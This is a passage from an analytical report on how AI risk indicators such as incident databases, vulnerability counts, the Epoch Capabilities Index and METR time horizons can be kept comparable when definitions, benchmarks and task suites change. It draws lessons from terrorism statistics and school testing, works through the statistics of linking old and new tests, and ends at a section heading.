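The measure of use also has to match the harm. Accidents with driverless cars can be counted per kilometre driven, and bad medical advice from chatbots per conversation. Fraud with faked voices has no good measure of use, because nobody counts how often criminals run a model on their own computers.

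The effect of press attention on incident counts is harder to remove. One approach is to count only severe incidents, such as deaths, which journalists are less likely to miss in any year. Another is to use reports required by law. California and the EU now require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents, but counts based on these reports depend on the legal definition of an incident. OpenAI's internal plan for safety incidents covers more than the law does, so the company's own count could rise while the number it reports to regulators stays the same.

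Incident counts for the most recent year look too low because editors keep adding older cases. The AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition. Its 2025 edition described the 233 incidents of 2024 as a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 count had grown to about 149. Comparing the two first counts, 123 and 233, gives an increase of 89%. This comparison is fairer because both years had been open to new entries for about the same time, whereas the 56.4% figure uses a 2023 count that includes an extra year of late entries.

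Changing a database's inclusion rules can raise or lower its count, and only the people who run the database can say by how much. Better search software raises an automated monitor's count, just as a broader definition would, and it would do the same to RAND's count of biological tools.

### Software flaws: more found or more exploited?

Records of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system, are much better than records of AI incidents. Researchers and companies report vulnerabilities to a shared catalogue, which gives each one a number. By mid-November 2026, the catalogue had more than twice as many new flaws for that year as for all of 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers had exploited stayed near 1.4%.

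The first series measures how many flaws are discovered, and most of them were already in the software before anyone found them. The count can therefore double without programmers becoming more careless. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The increase could even be good news if developers repair the flaws before attackers use them. The comparison slightly understates the increase because it sets ten and a half months against all twelve months of 2025. At the same pace, the full-year total would be about 2.3 times the 2025 total.

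In the second series, the share of flaws exploited held steady while the total number of flaws doubled, so attackers exploited about twice as many, up from about 700 (1.4% of 50,000) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). The steady share therefore doesn't show that nothing has got worse.

If AI tools had mainly added trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen, but it stayed steady. Either the new flaws are about as useful to attackers as the old ones, or attackers have become better at using the less promising ones. The two series are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

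Neither series measures damage, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it against a single company or a million computers. The share for 2026 may also rise later, because attackers have had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws recorded in November, and defenders often discover an attack long after it happened. To compare the two years fairly, VulnCheck could report the share of flaws that attackers exploited within, say, 90 days of publication.

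### The Global Terrorism Database

Terrorism researchers have faced these problems for longer. The Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland's START centre maintains, covers attacks since 1970, but four organisations collected the data in turn. The first, the Pinkerton security company, recorded attacks as they happened until 1997. A second team covered 1998 to early 2008, partly by searching old news. A third took over in April 2008, and START has collected the data on attacks since late 2011. The record cards for 1993 were lost in an office move, and researchers have never fully recovered that year's data.

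START warns users of its Global Terrorism Database that differences in the number of attacks before and after 1998, April 2008 and 2012 may come at least partly from changes in how the data was collected. The database has about 5,100 attacks for 2011 and about 8,500 for 2012, when START had begun using software to sift far more news articles. Terrorism was also increasing at the time, especially in Iraq, so the rise of two-thirds is probably due to both more attacks and better searching. Because nobody ran the old and new methods side by side for a year, there is no reliable way to separate the two effects.

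START handled disagreements about definitions better. People dispute what counts as terrorism, so its database records whether each attack met each of several criteria, such as having a political, economic, religious or social goal. Users can apply a stricter definition and recalculate the whole series. An AI incident database could do the same by recording whether each case involved actual harm or a near miss, and whether someone had confirmed that an AI system caused it.

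### How to change a definition without losing the trend

Publishers can't realistically freeze definitions, because early ones are often wrong. Anthropic has twice revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, in April and July 2026, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Consistency isn't a good enough reason to keep a bad definition, and publishers can change one while still letting readers follow the trend.

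The easiest step is to give every definition a version number and report that number with every result. "High under version 2" is more useful than "High", especially after a company has redefined the word. Incident totals should likewise come with the version number of the inclusion rules and the date of the count, so that readers can allow for late entries.

Publishers should also keep a change log that gives reasons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all 12 of the policies it compared include some provision for updates, but such a provision doesn't guarantee that changes will be explained. Anthropic (2026), one of the better examples, lists every version with its date and includes copies of several with the changes marked. But the log gives the least detail where readers need it most. Its entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 consists of two sentences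 and a link to a blog post.

The best entries describe a borderline case. In July Anthropic considered a case in which AI progress stayed at a constant speed but would have been much slower without AI tools. It decided that this would not cross the threshold for automated research, because the threshold is meant to capture acceleration. Anyone can now apply the definition to that case. Readers can't tell from the May 2026 entry on new biological weapons whether any existing model's rating would change, because the only explanation given is that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern".

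A log can explain a change in the rules, but to measure the change's effect, the publisher has to rescore old cases under the new rules, as the GHS Index researchers did. Rescoring is fairly easy for thresholds, because a company has only a few recent models and should still have their test results. For incidents, rescoring a sample is enough, but the sample must include cases the editors rejected as well as those they accepted.

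Suppose a database accepted 400 submissions last year and rejected 600, then broadened parts of its definition and narrowed others. The editors recode 100 accepted and 100 rejected cases under the new rules. They find that 90 of the accepted cases still qualify and 10 of the rejected ones now do. Last year's total under the new rules is about 420 (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600), give or take roughly 40. If this year's count is 430, the apparent rise from 400 could easily come from the new rules. If the editors had recoded only accepted cases, they would have estimated last year's total at 360 and reported a 19% rise.

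US health statisticians did this on a much larger scale when a new international classification of diseases came into use for death certificates in 1999. They coded most of the deaths from 1996 under both the old and the new rules. Under the new rules, about 30% fewer deaths counted as influenza or pneumonia, and about 55% more counted as Alzheimer's disease. Without this comparison, the change in rules would have looked like a real fall in influenza and pneumonia deaths and a real rise in Alzheimer's deaths.

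Automated monitors that keep the original articles can recode their entire archive whenever their software changes, which is one of their advantages over human editors. Recoding can't recover articles from news sites that the old software never searched, so widening the search still causes a break in the incident counts.

The most reliable method is to report under both the old and new definitions for a transition period, because this covers new cases as well as old ones. OpenAI could rate its next few models under both its current framework and the replacement, and publish the ratings side by side. An incident database could publish two totals for a year. Reporting both results shows how the definitions differ in practice and protects the publisher from suspicion that it changed the rules to get a better result.

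Dual reporting takes extra work, and two ratings for one model may confuse people who only want to know whether it is safe. The publisher can limit both problems by making one definition official and setting an end point for the other. The transition should probably last a set number of releases rather than a set number of months, because a company might release only one major model in a year. Readers would then have a single pair of ratings, and if both were High, they would learn very little about how the two definitions differ.

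## How can results from old and new tests be put on one scale?

AI models often saturate a benchmark within a year or two of its release. An assessor who replaces it has to work out whether higher scores on the new test come from better models or easier questions. School examiners have dealt with this problem for decades, and AI assessors can learn from one of their failures.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a national sample of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. Reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply between 1984 and 1986 that NAEP's director called the drop "unbelievable", according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). Scores for 13-year-olds looked normal, and other reading tests showed no similar fall. The staff even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset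 the pupils.

In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control but couldn't identify what caused the fall in reading scores from 1984 to 1986. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a government panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration. In 1986 NAEP had tested pupils 22 days earlier in the year and asked them more background questions. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the fall was real.

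To investigate the steep fall in 1986 reading scores, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to pupils in 1988. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports the study's conclusion that the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Reading had declined only slightly and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) also attributes the apparent drop only "in part" to the order and context of the questions. The study's advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," has become a maxim among test designers.

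NAEP followed this advice by splitting into two assessments. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how the "long-term trend" assessment kept the same booklets and procedures from then on, while the main assessment could change with the curriculum. But an unchanged question can still become easier or harder. One science question about acid rain became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the subject was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. NAEP's analysts therefore check in each round whether the old questions still work as they did, and drop those that don't.

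### Shared questions and shared test-takers

Linking puts results from different tests on one scale by using something the tests share, called an anchor. An anchor can be a question, a whole benchmark or an AI model.

Suppose last year's pupils averaged 65% on the old test and this year's average 70% on a new one. The two tests have 20 questions in common, and both groups got 60% of those right. The groups are then probably equally able, and the new test is about five points easier. This works only if the shared questions cover the same material as the whole test and appear in the same context each time, a condition that was not met in 1986.

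Examiners can also link two tests by giving both to the same people, or by dividing people between them at random. AI models are convenient for this because they can take any number of tests without tiring, but many don't stay available for long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that developers typically stop serving a model version after sixteen months. An assessor who waits two years to introduce a new test may have no old models left to run on it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

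Linking adds its own uncertainty. PISA, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds, repeats some questions in every round, and a country's trend depends partly on which questions those are. Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020), in *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, explain that PISA reports this uncertainty as a "link error", separately from the error that comes from testing only a sample of pupils. In the simplest case,

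linking error ≈ s / √k

where k is the number of anchors and s is the standard deviation of the changes in their difficulty between editions. If s is 0.3 units, ten anchors give an error of about 0.09 and forty give about 0.05. Testing more pupils doesn't reduce this error, because they all answer the same anchor questions.

The formula covers random differences between anchors, but not a change that affects all of them at once. When PISA moved from paper to computers in 2015, Germany's average science score fell from 524 to 509 and the OECD average fell by eight points. In an earlier trial that randomly assigned pupils to paper or computer, the computer questions had proved harder overall. PISA adjusted for this but assumed that the effect was the same in every country. Robitzsch and colleagues reanalysed the German data and concluded that the switch could have seriously distorted Germany's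 trend. A new scaffold for AI agents could affect a benchmark in the same way. Assessors could measure the effect by running some models with both the old and new scaffolds.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The most ambitious attempt to link AI tests is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Ho and colleagues set out the method in 2025. It resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. The formula is

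score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the AI model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. It is high when all the tasks are about equally hard.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%.

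The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. For example, the formula gives a model with C = 2 a score of σ(1), or 73%, on a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 1. Adding 10 to both C and D leaves the difference at 1, so the score is the same. Multiplying C and D by 10 instead, and dividing α by 10, also leaves the score unchanged, because 0.1 × (20 − 10) is still 1.

Ho and colleagues settle both choices by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The scores then determine every other value. Other researchers anchor their scales differently. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 at zero. A capability of 2 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a capability of 2 in another, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not the same temperature as 20 degrees Fahrenheit.

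Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to connect old models with new ones. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (2.65).

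### A worked example of a link

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Only model B has taken both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 95% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

1. A score of 95% on a test with difficulty 0 means that B's capability is 2.94, since σ(2.94) = 0.95.
2. A score of 27% means that B is 0.99 units below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is about 3.94.
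3. A score of 73% means that C is 0.99 units above the new test's difficulty, so C's capability is about 4.93.

The link places C on the old scale even though C never took the old test, but C's estimate now depends on B's old score. If B had scored 97% instead of 95%, its capability would have been 3.48, and the estimates for the new test and for C would both have risen by 0.53. A difference of two questions in a hundred would thus have raised both estimates by about a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

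The same two points matter much less in the middle of the range:

| Change in B's old score | Change in C's estimate | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 0.08 | 2 months |
| 80% to 82% | 0.13 | 3 months |
| 90% to 92% | 0.25 | 5 months |
| 95% to 97% | 0.53 | 12 months |
| 97% to 99% | 1.12 | 24 months |

A link between the old and new scales is unreliable if it is based on models that score near the top of the old test. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 3% of the old test's answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 97%, and retesting cannot show how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

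A real index is more reliable than this example because it uses many links at once. Ho and colleagues' fitting method also gives little weight to nearly saturated scores, since a large change in capability barely alters them. The risk of error is greatest when few models have taken both the old and new tests, and most of those scored very high on the old one or very low on the new one. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. An assessor should therefore introduce a new test while good models still score around 50% to 80% on the old one.

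### How past scores move

For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Based on the capability scores in Ho and colleagues' paper, the 0.55-unit yearly trend equals roughly 13 to 16 index points a year, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a new high of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

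A model's published score can change in two ways without anyone retesting the model. The more common way is through new results, which can slightly alter the other estimates because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. Epoch AI also warns that the two calibration points "may be revisited", which would rescale every score at once.

In the worked example, suppose a third model later takes both tests and scores 88% on the old one and 20% on the new one. This link alone would put the new test's difficulty at 3.38 instead of 3.94. Averaging the two links gives 3.66, which lowers C's capability from 4.93 to 4.65. That drop is equivalent to half a year of progress, even though C's answers haven't changed.

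These revisions improve the scores by using more evidence, and they work like the rescoring of the Global Health Security Index. But because of them, a score printed in last year's report shouldn't be compared with one from this year's. Assessors should take both scores from the same version of the index and record its date. They should also save a copy of each version, so that readers can see how much of a change in the trend came from new models and how much from revised estimates of old ones.

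Anthropic has used its own version of the index to track the pace of AI progress. This is a sensible use of a linked scale if the scale's unit stays the same size from year to year. A company's version can differ from the public one if it includes different tests.

### Is there one ability to measure?

Ho and colleagues describe each model with a single number, although they don't believe AI ability has only one dimension. The simplification works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explains on average 71% of the variation in results. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as is true of people taking intelligence tests.

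Some models score higher or lower on particular tests than their overall capability predicts, and these exceptions follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

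Specialisation matters most when the old and new tests cover different subjects. In the worked example, suppose the old test covers general knowledge and the new one covers programming. If B, the model that connects the two tests, is a programming specialist, it might score 50% on the new test instead of 27%. The new test's estimated difficulty would then fall to 2.94 and C's estimated capability to 3.94, a drop equal to almost two years of progress, even though neither C nor the test has changed.

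Kolen similarly argues that, in NAEP, links between tests with different content are much weaker than links between two versions of one test. Even two tests of the same skill can show different trends. For example, the main NAEP assessment showed larger relative gains in high-school writing than the long-term assessment did.

The mix of benchmarks also determines what "general" means. Because Ho and colleagues use the average score on each benchmark instead of the results on individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If test designers published five new programming benchmarks and only one on medicine, the index would shift towards programming even if nobody intended it. A yearly report should therefore list the benchmarks added and removed, and show whether the trend is similar without those changes.

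### Do the anchors stay constant?

An anchor can stop working properly even if its questions stay the same. For AI, the main cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. The score then overstates the model's abilities.

Contamination of an old test can inflate the estimates for models that never took it. Suppose B would have scored only 90% on the old test if it hadn't seen some of the questions. Its true capability is then 2.20 instead of 2.94, the new test is easier than estimated, and C's capability is 4.19 instead of 4.93. The leaked questions therefore raised C's estimate by 0.74, which is equivalent to more than a year of progress.

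In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) checked a set of anchors for this kind of drift. The paper estimates how fast AI prices are falling after accounting for better quality, much as statisticians do for computers. To measure quality, Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models. Ten anchor benchmarks link the older part of the scale to the newer part. Each has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after it, and still distinguishes between recent models.

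The most direct test for contamination compares models released before a benchmark's publication with models released afterwards. Seven of the ten anchor benchmarks were so old that almost no model predated them, so Zhu also checked whether models with the same estimated capability scored similarly on each anchor regardless of their release year, as they should if the anchor is sound. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way failed.

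Contamination could explain the failures, but so could other differences between older and newer models, such as changes in what developers train for. Another weakness is that developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks, and they can choose which results to publish.

When Zhu removed the six suspect anchors and rebuilt the scale, the models stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.998). But the estimated fall in prices changed a lot, as the table shows for Zhu's three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates.

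| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall in price, all ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Use each capability estimate as if it were exact | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average of similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Draw many plausible capabilities for each model (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |

The drop in the last row is small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. A price index depends on how far apart the models are, because it measures how much extra capability buyers get for their money. Two scales can rank the models in the same order and still put different distances between them.

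In an AI risk assessment, suspect anchors may do little harm to a ranking, but an assessor who reports that progress has doubled in speed should publish the trend with and without those anchors. Zhu's audit doesn't show which trend is right, since the anchors that passed may also be flawed.

Epoch AI guards against selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that developers can still train their models for particular tests. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind closed ones.

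### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If so, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is a slightly bigger advance than the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can know whether equal steps on Ho and colleagues' index represent equal gains in AI capability. A thermometer has equal steps because physics gives temperature a meaning apart from any particular thermometer, but no such theory exists for intelligence. The steps on the index come from the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose mainly because it is simple and conventional.

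Another S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, often fits test scores about as well as the logistic curve, but the two can imply different capability gains from the same scores. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 99% represents a capability gain 4.6 times as large as a rise from 27% to 50%. Under the normal curve, the first gain is 3.8 times as large as the second.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks with current models in mind. If new tests separate the latest models more finely than old tests separated earlier ones, recent progress can look faster. In principle the formula's slopes correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Examiners who link tests across school years have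 met a similar problem: different methods can make the same pupils' progress appear to speed up or slow down as they get older.

The dispute affects a prominent finding by Ho and colleagues that frontier progress sped up in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis points out that many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at around the same time as the first reasoning models, which are especially good at such tasks. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from the choice of tests.

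Lewis admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. A real acceleration remains plausible, because reasoning models were an advance and test designers had good reason to measure what they could do. But when Ho and colleagues applied their method for detecting accelerations to simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an apparent acceleration as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

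This casts little doubt on the direction of progress or the rough order of the models, and Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better model. The argument is about how much better one model is than another, and it applies to other measures too. The same years of progress look like a fairly straight line on Epoch AI's index but a steep exponential curve when measured by the length of task that agents can complete.

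### Can a general index stand in for a measure of one risk?

An assessor who tracks biological or cyber risk might want to use the general index because it covers more models and a longer period than most specialised tests. Abilities tend to rise together, so a model with a much higher general score will probably also be better at hacking or laboratory planning.

But the index can underrate or omit the models that matter most for a particular risk. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Many of the biological tools that RAND rated wouldn't have a score at all, since a program that designs proteins can't take tests of mathematics or programming. Like other measures of capability, the index also doesn't measure safeguards.

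The general scale doesn't show the score at which a model becomes dangerous either. Epoch AI says that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves", so a regulator couldn't justify a limit of, say, 160 without separate evidence of what models at that level can do. That evidence would have to come from tests of the dangerous task itself, and the link between general scores and results on those tests could weaken as developers changed how they train their models.

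Epoch AI offers a partial solution by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that aren't in the general one. To be included in any of the three, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, which excludes models whose only results are close to zero or saturation. The rule is sensible because links between tests become fragile near the ends of the scale.

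Epoch AI puts its specialised indexes on the same scale as its general one. A score of 160 for mathematics means the model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. This is useful for finding a model's strengths, but a hospital couldn't tell from a cyber score of 160 whether the model could break into its network.

The general index is more useful as a source of predictions. An assessor can use a model's general score to predict its result on a particular risk test, then compare the prediction with the actual result. Suppose the predicted score on a virology test is 40%. If the model scores 65%, the developer may have trained it heavily on biology, or the questions may have leaked. If it scores 10%, the model may lack the knowledge or may have refused to answer, so the assessor should read the transcripts before recording low capability.

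## Have evaluation suites kept their trends intact as the tests changed?

An organisation that runs its own evaluation suite controls the tasks, the scaffold and the marking, so it can test old and new models in the same way. The best-known example is METR's suite, which produces a chart of AI models' "time horizons". METR has revised the method several times since March 2025 and has published enough detail for outsiders to see how each revision affected the trend.

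A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to the work a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark them.

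### From passes and fails to hours

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent on every task several times and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
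- β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. The formula gives it a 67% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is h × (¼)^(1/β), or 30 minutes. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

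Hours have a meaning outside the test, unlike points on Epoch AI's index. In theory, METR could replace every task and still report results in the same unit. But the old and new results would be comparable only if the new two-hour tasks were about as hard for AI as the old ones.

### New tasks and a new platform

In January 2026 METR replaced the first version of its task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15, and altered the instructions or human times of 53 others. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, or 45%, were therefore unchanged from TH1. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

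METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the old chart. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and very old models such as GPT-2 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR left out others because they were far behind the best models at release and were unlikely to affect the trend.

| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
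| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, although the one for the later GPT-4 falls just below its interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. But estimates for older models fell while those for recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one.

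With METR's new task suite, the estimated doubling time of horizons for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a slight change in what the suite measures.

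METR's old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the current rate at about the same level after the revision, yet called faster progress "the most relevant news from the update". Much of the difference from the familiar seven-month doubling time comes from starting the trend line later.

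Both versions give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it reused their TH1 figures. The two trend lines therefore share their three earliest points, which makes their agreement less reassuring because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope.

### What the overlap runs showed

METR changed the tasks and the platform together, but ran three models on every combination of the two. The figures are 50% time horizons in minutes.

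| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of platform, Vivaria or Inspect, made almost no difference on the new tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. Switching to the new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. All these estimates have wide margins of error, but they support METR's conclusion that the platform accounted for only a small share of the revision.

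METR compared its old and new test suites before publishing, printed the old and new figures side by side, and released the data. It also tested an early GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before those models were withdrawn. Otherwise, neither model could have been used to link the old results to the new ones. Few publishers of AI assessments have done this much. NAEP did not run a similar comparison until two years after its puzzling 1986 reading scores.

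However, 19 models have a figure only from the old suite, TH1. On that suite, Grok 4 has a horizon of 109 minutes and o3 has 94. On the new suite, o3 has 121, so comparing Grok 4's old figure with o3's new one would reverse their order. An FAQ answer on METR's own page still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old estimate, not the new one.

Changes in the mix of tasks could not affect a trend fitted to the 102 unchanged tasks alone, but that trend would be noisier, especially for the best models.

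### A correction, and a shortage of hard tasks

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. The fitting procedure had included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The January figures still contain the error, so they aren't comparable with figures METR published after the correction.

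METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. When METR's analyst counted all of its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it could drop more steeply. A model that became more reliable at simple tasks could therefore get a lower headline figure, although in this case the 80% horizon almost doubled.

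A few tasks can also have a large effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, compared with a difference of 5% to 10% for most models. Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR's analyst thought the scores looked legitimate. Still, leaving out the public tasks would have been equally defensible, and it would have lowered the top point on the chart by almost five hours.

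Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take about 16 months. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a benchmark that was "nearly saturated".

The suite had too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Giving readers this limit is more useful than giving them a precise but meaningless number. But the model's point stayed on the chart, and people can easily copy the chart without the notice.

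### Longer tasks, and tasks without an answer key

METR's next major update appeared on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research and describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

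Longer tasks extend the top of the scale, but they take a lot of work to time. METR typically has about four people try each task. For a 40-hour task, that is 160 hours of skilled work, and some of those people will fail. In TH1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. METR's analysis in March suggested that 80% of such estimates are within about a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160. As the suite adds longer tasks, the top of the trend depends more on experts' guesses, while the bottom is still based on measured times.

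Open-ended tasks create a different problem because people have to judge the answers. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show the direction of change but not its size. The researchers' standards could also rise as they see better work, as happened with voters on Chatbot Arena. METR could check this by mixing last year's designs in with the new ones without telling the researchers which are which.

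The older tasks remain easier to score, but that may make them less representative. Companies can most easily use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on problems that a computer can check. Progress on METR's automatically scored tasks may therefore be faster than progress on other work. OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. The trend on the original suite could stay consistent while becoming a worse guide to whether AI can automate research.

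Newsroom America also misstates the doubling time in METR's original chart of March 2025, giving four months instead of about seven. Four months is roughly the TH1.1 figure for models released since 2023, so Newsroom America has attributed a revised number to the edition before the revision.

### Is every doubling the same size?

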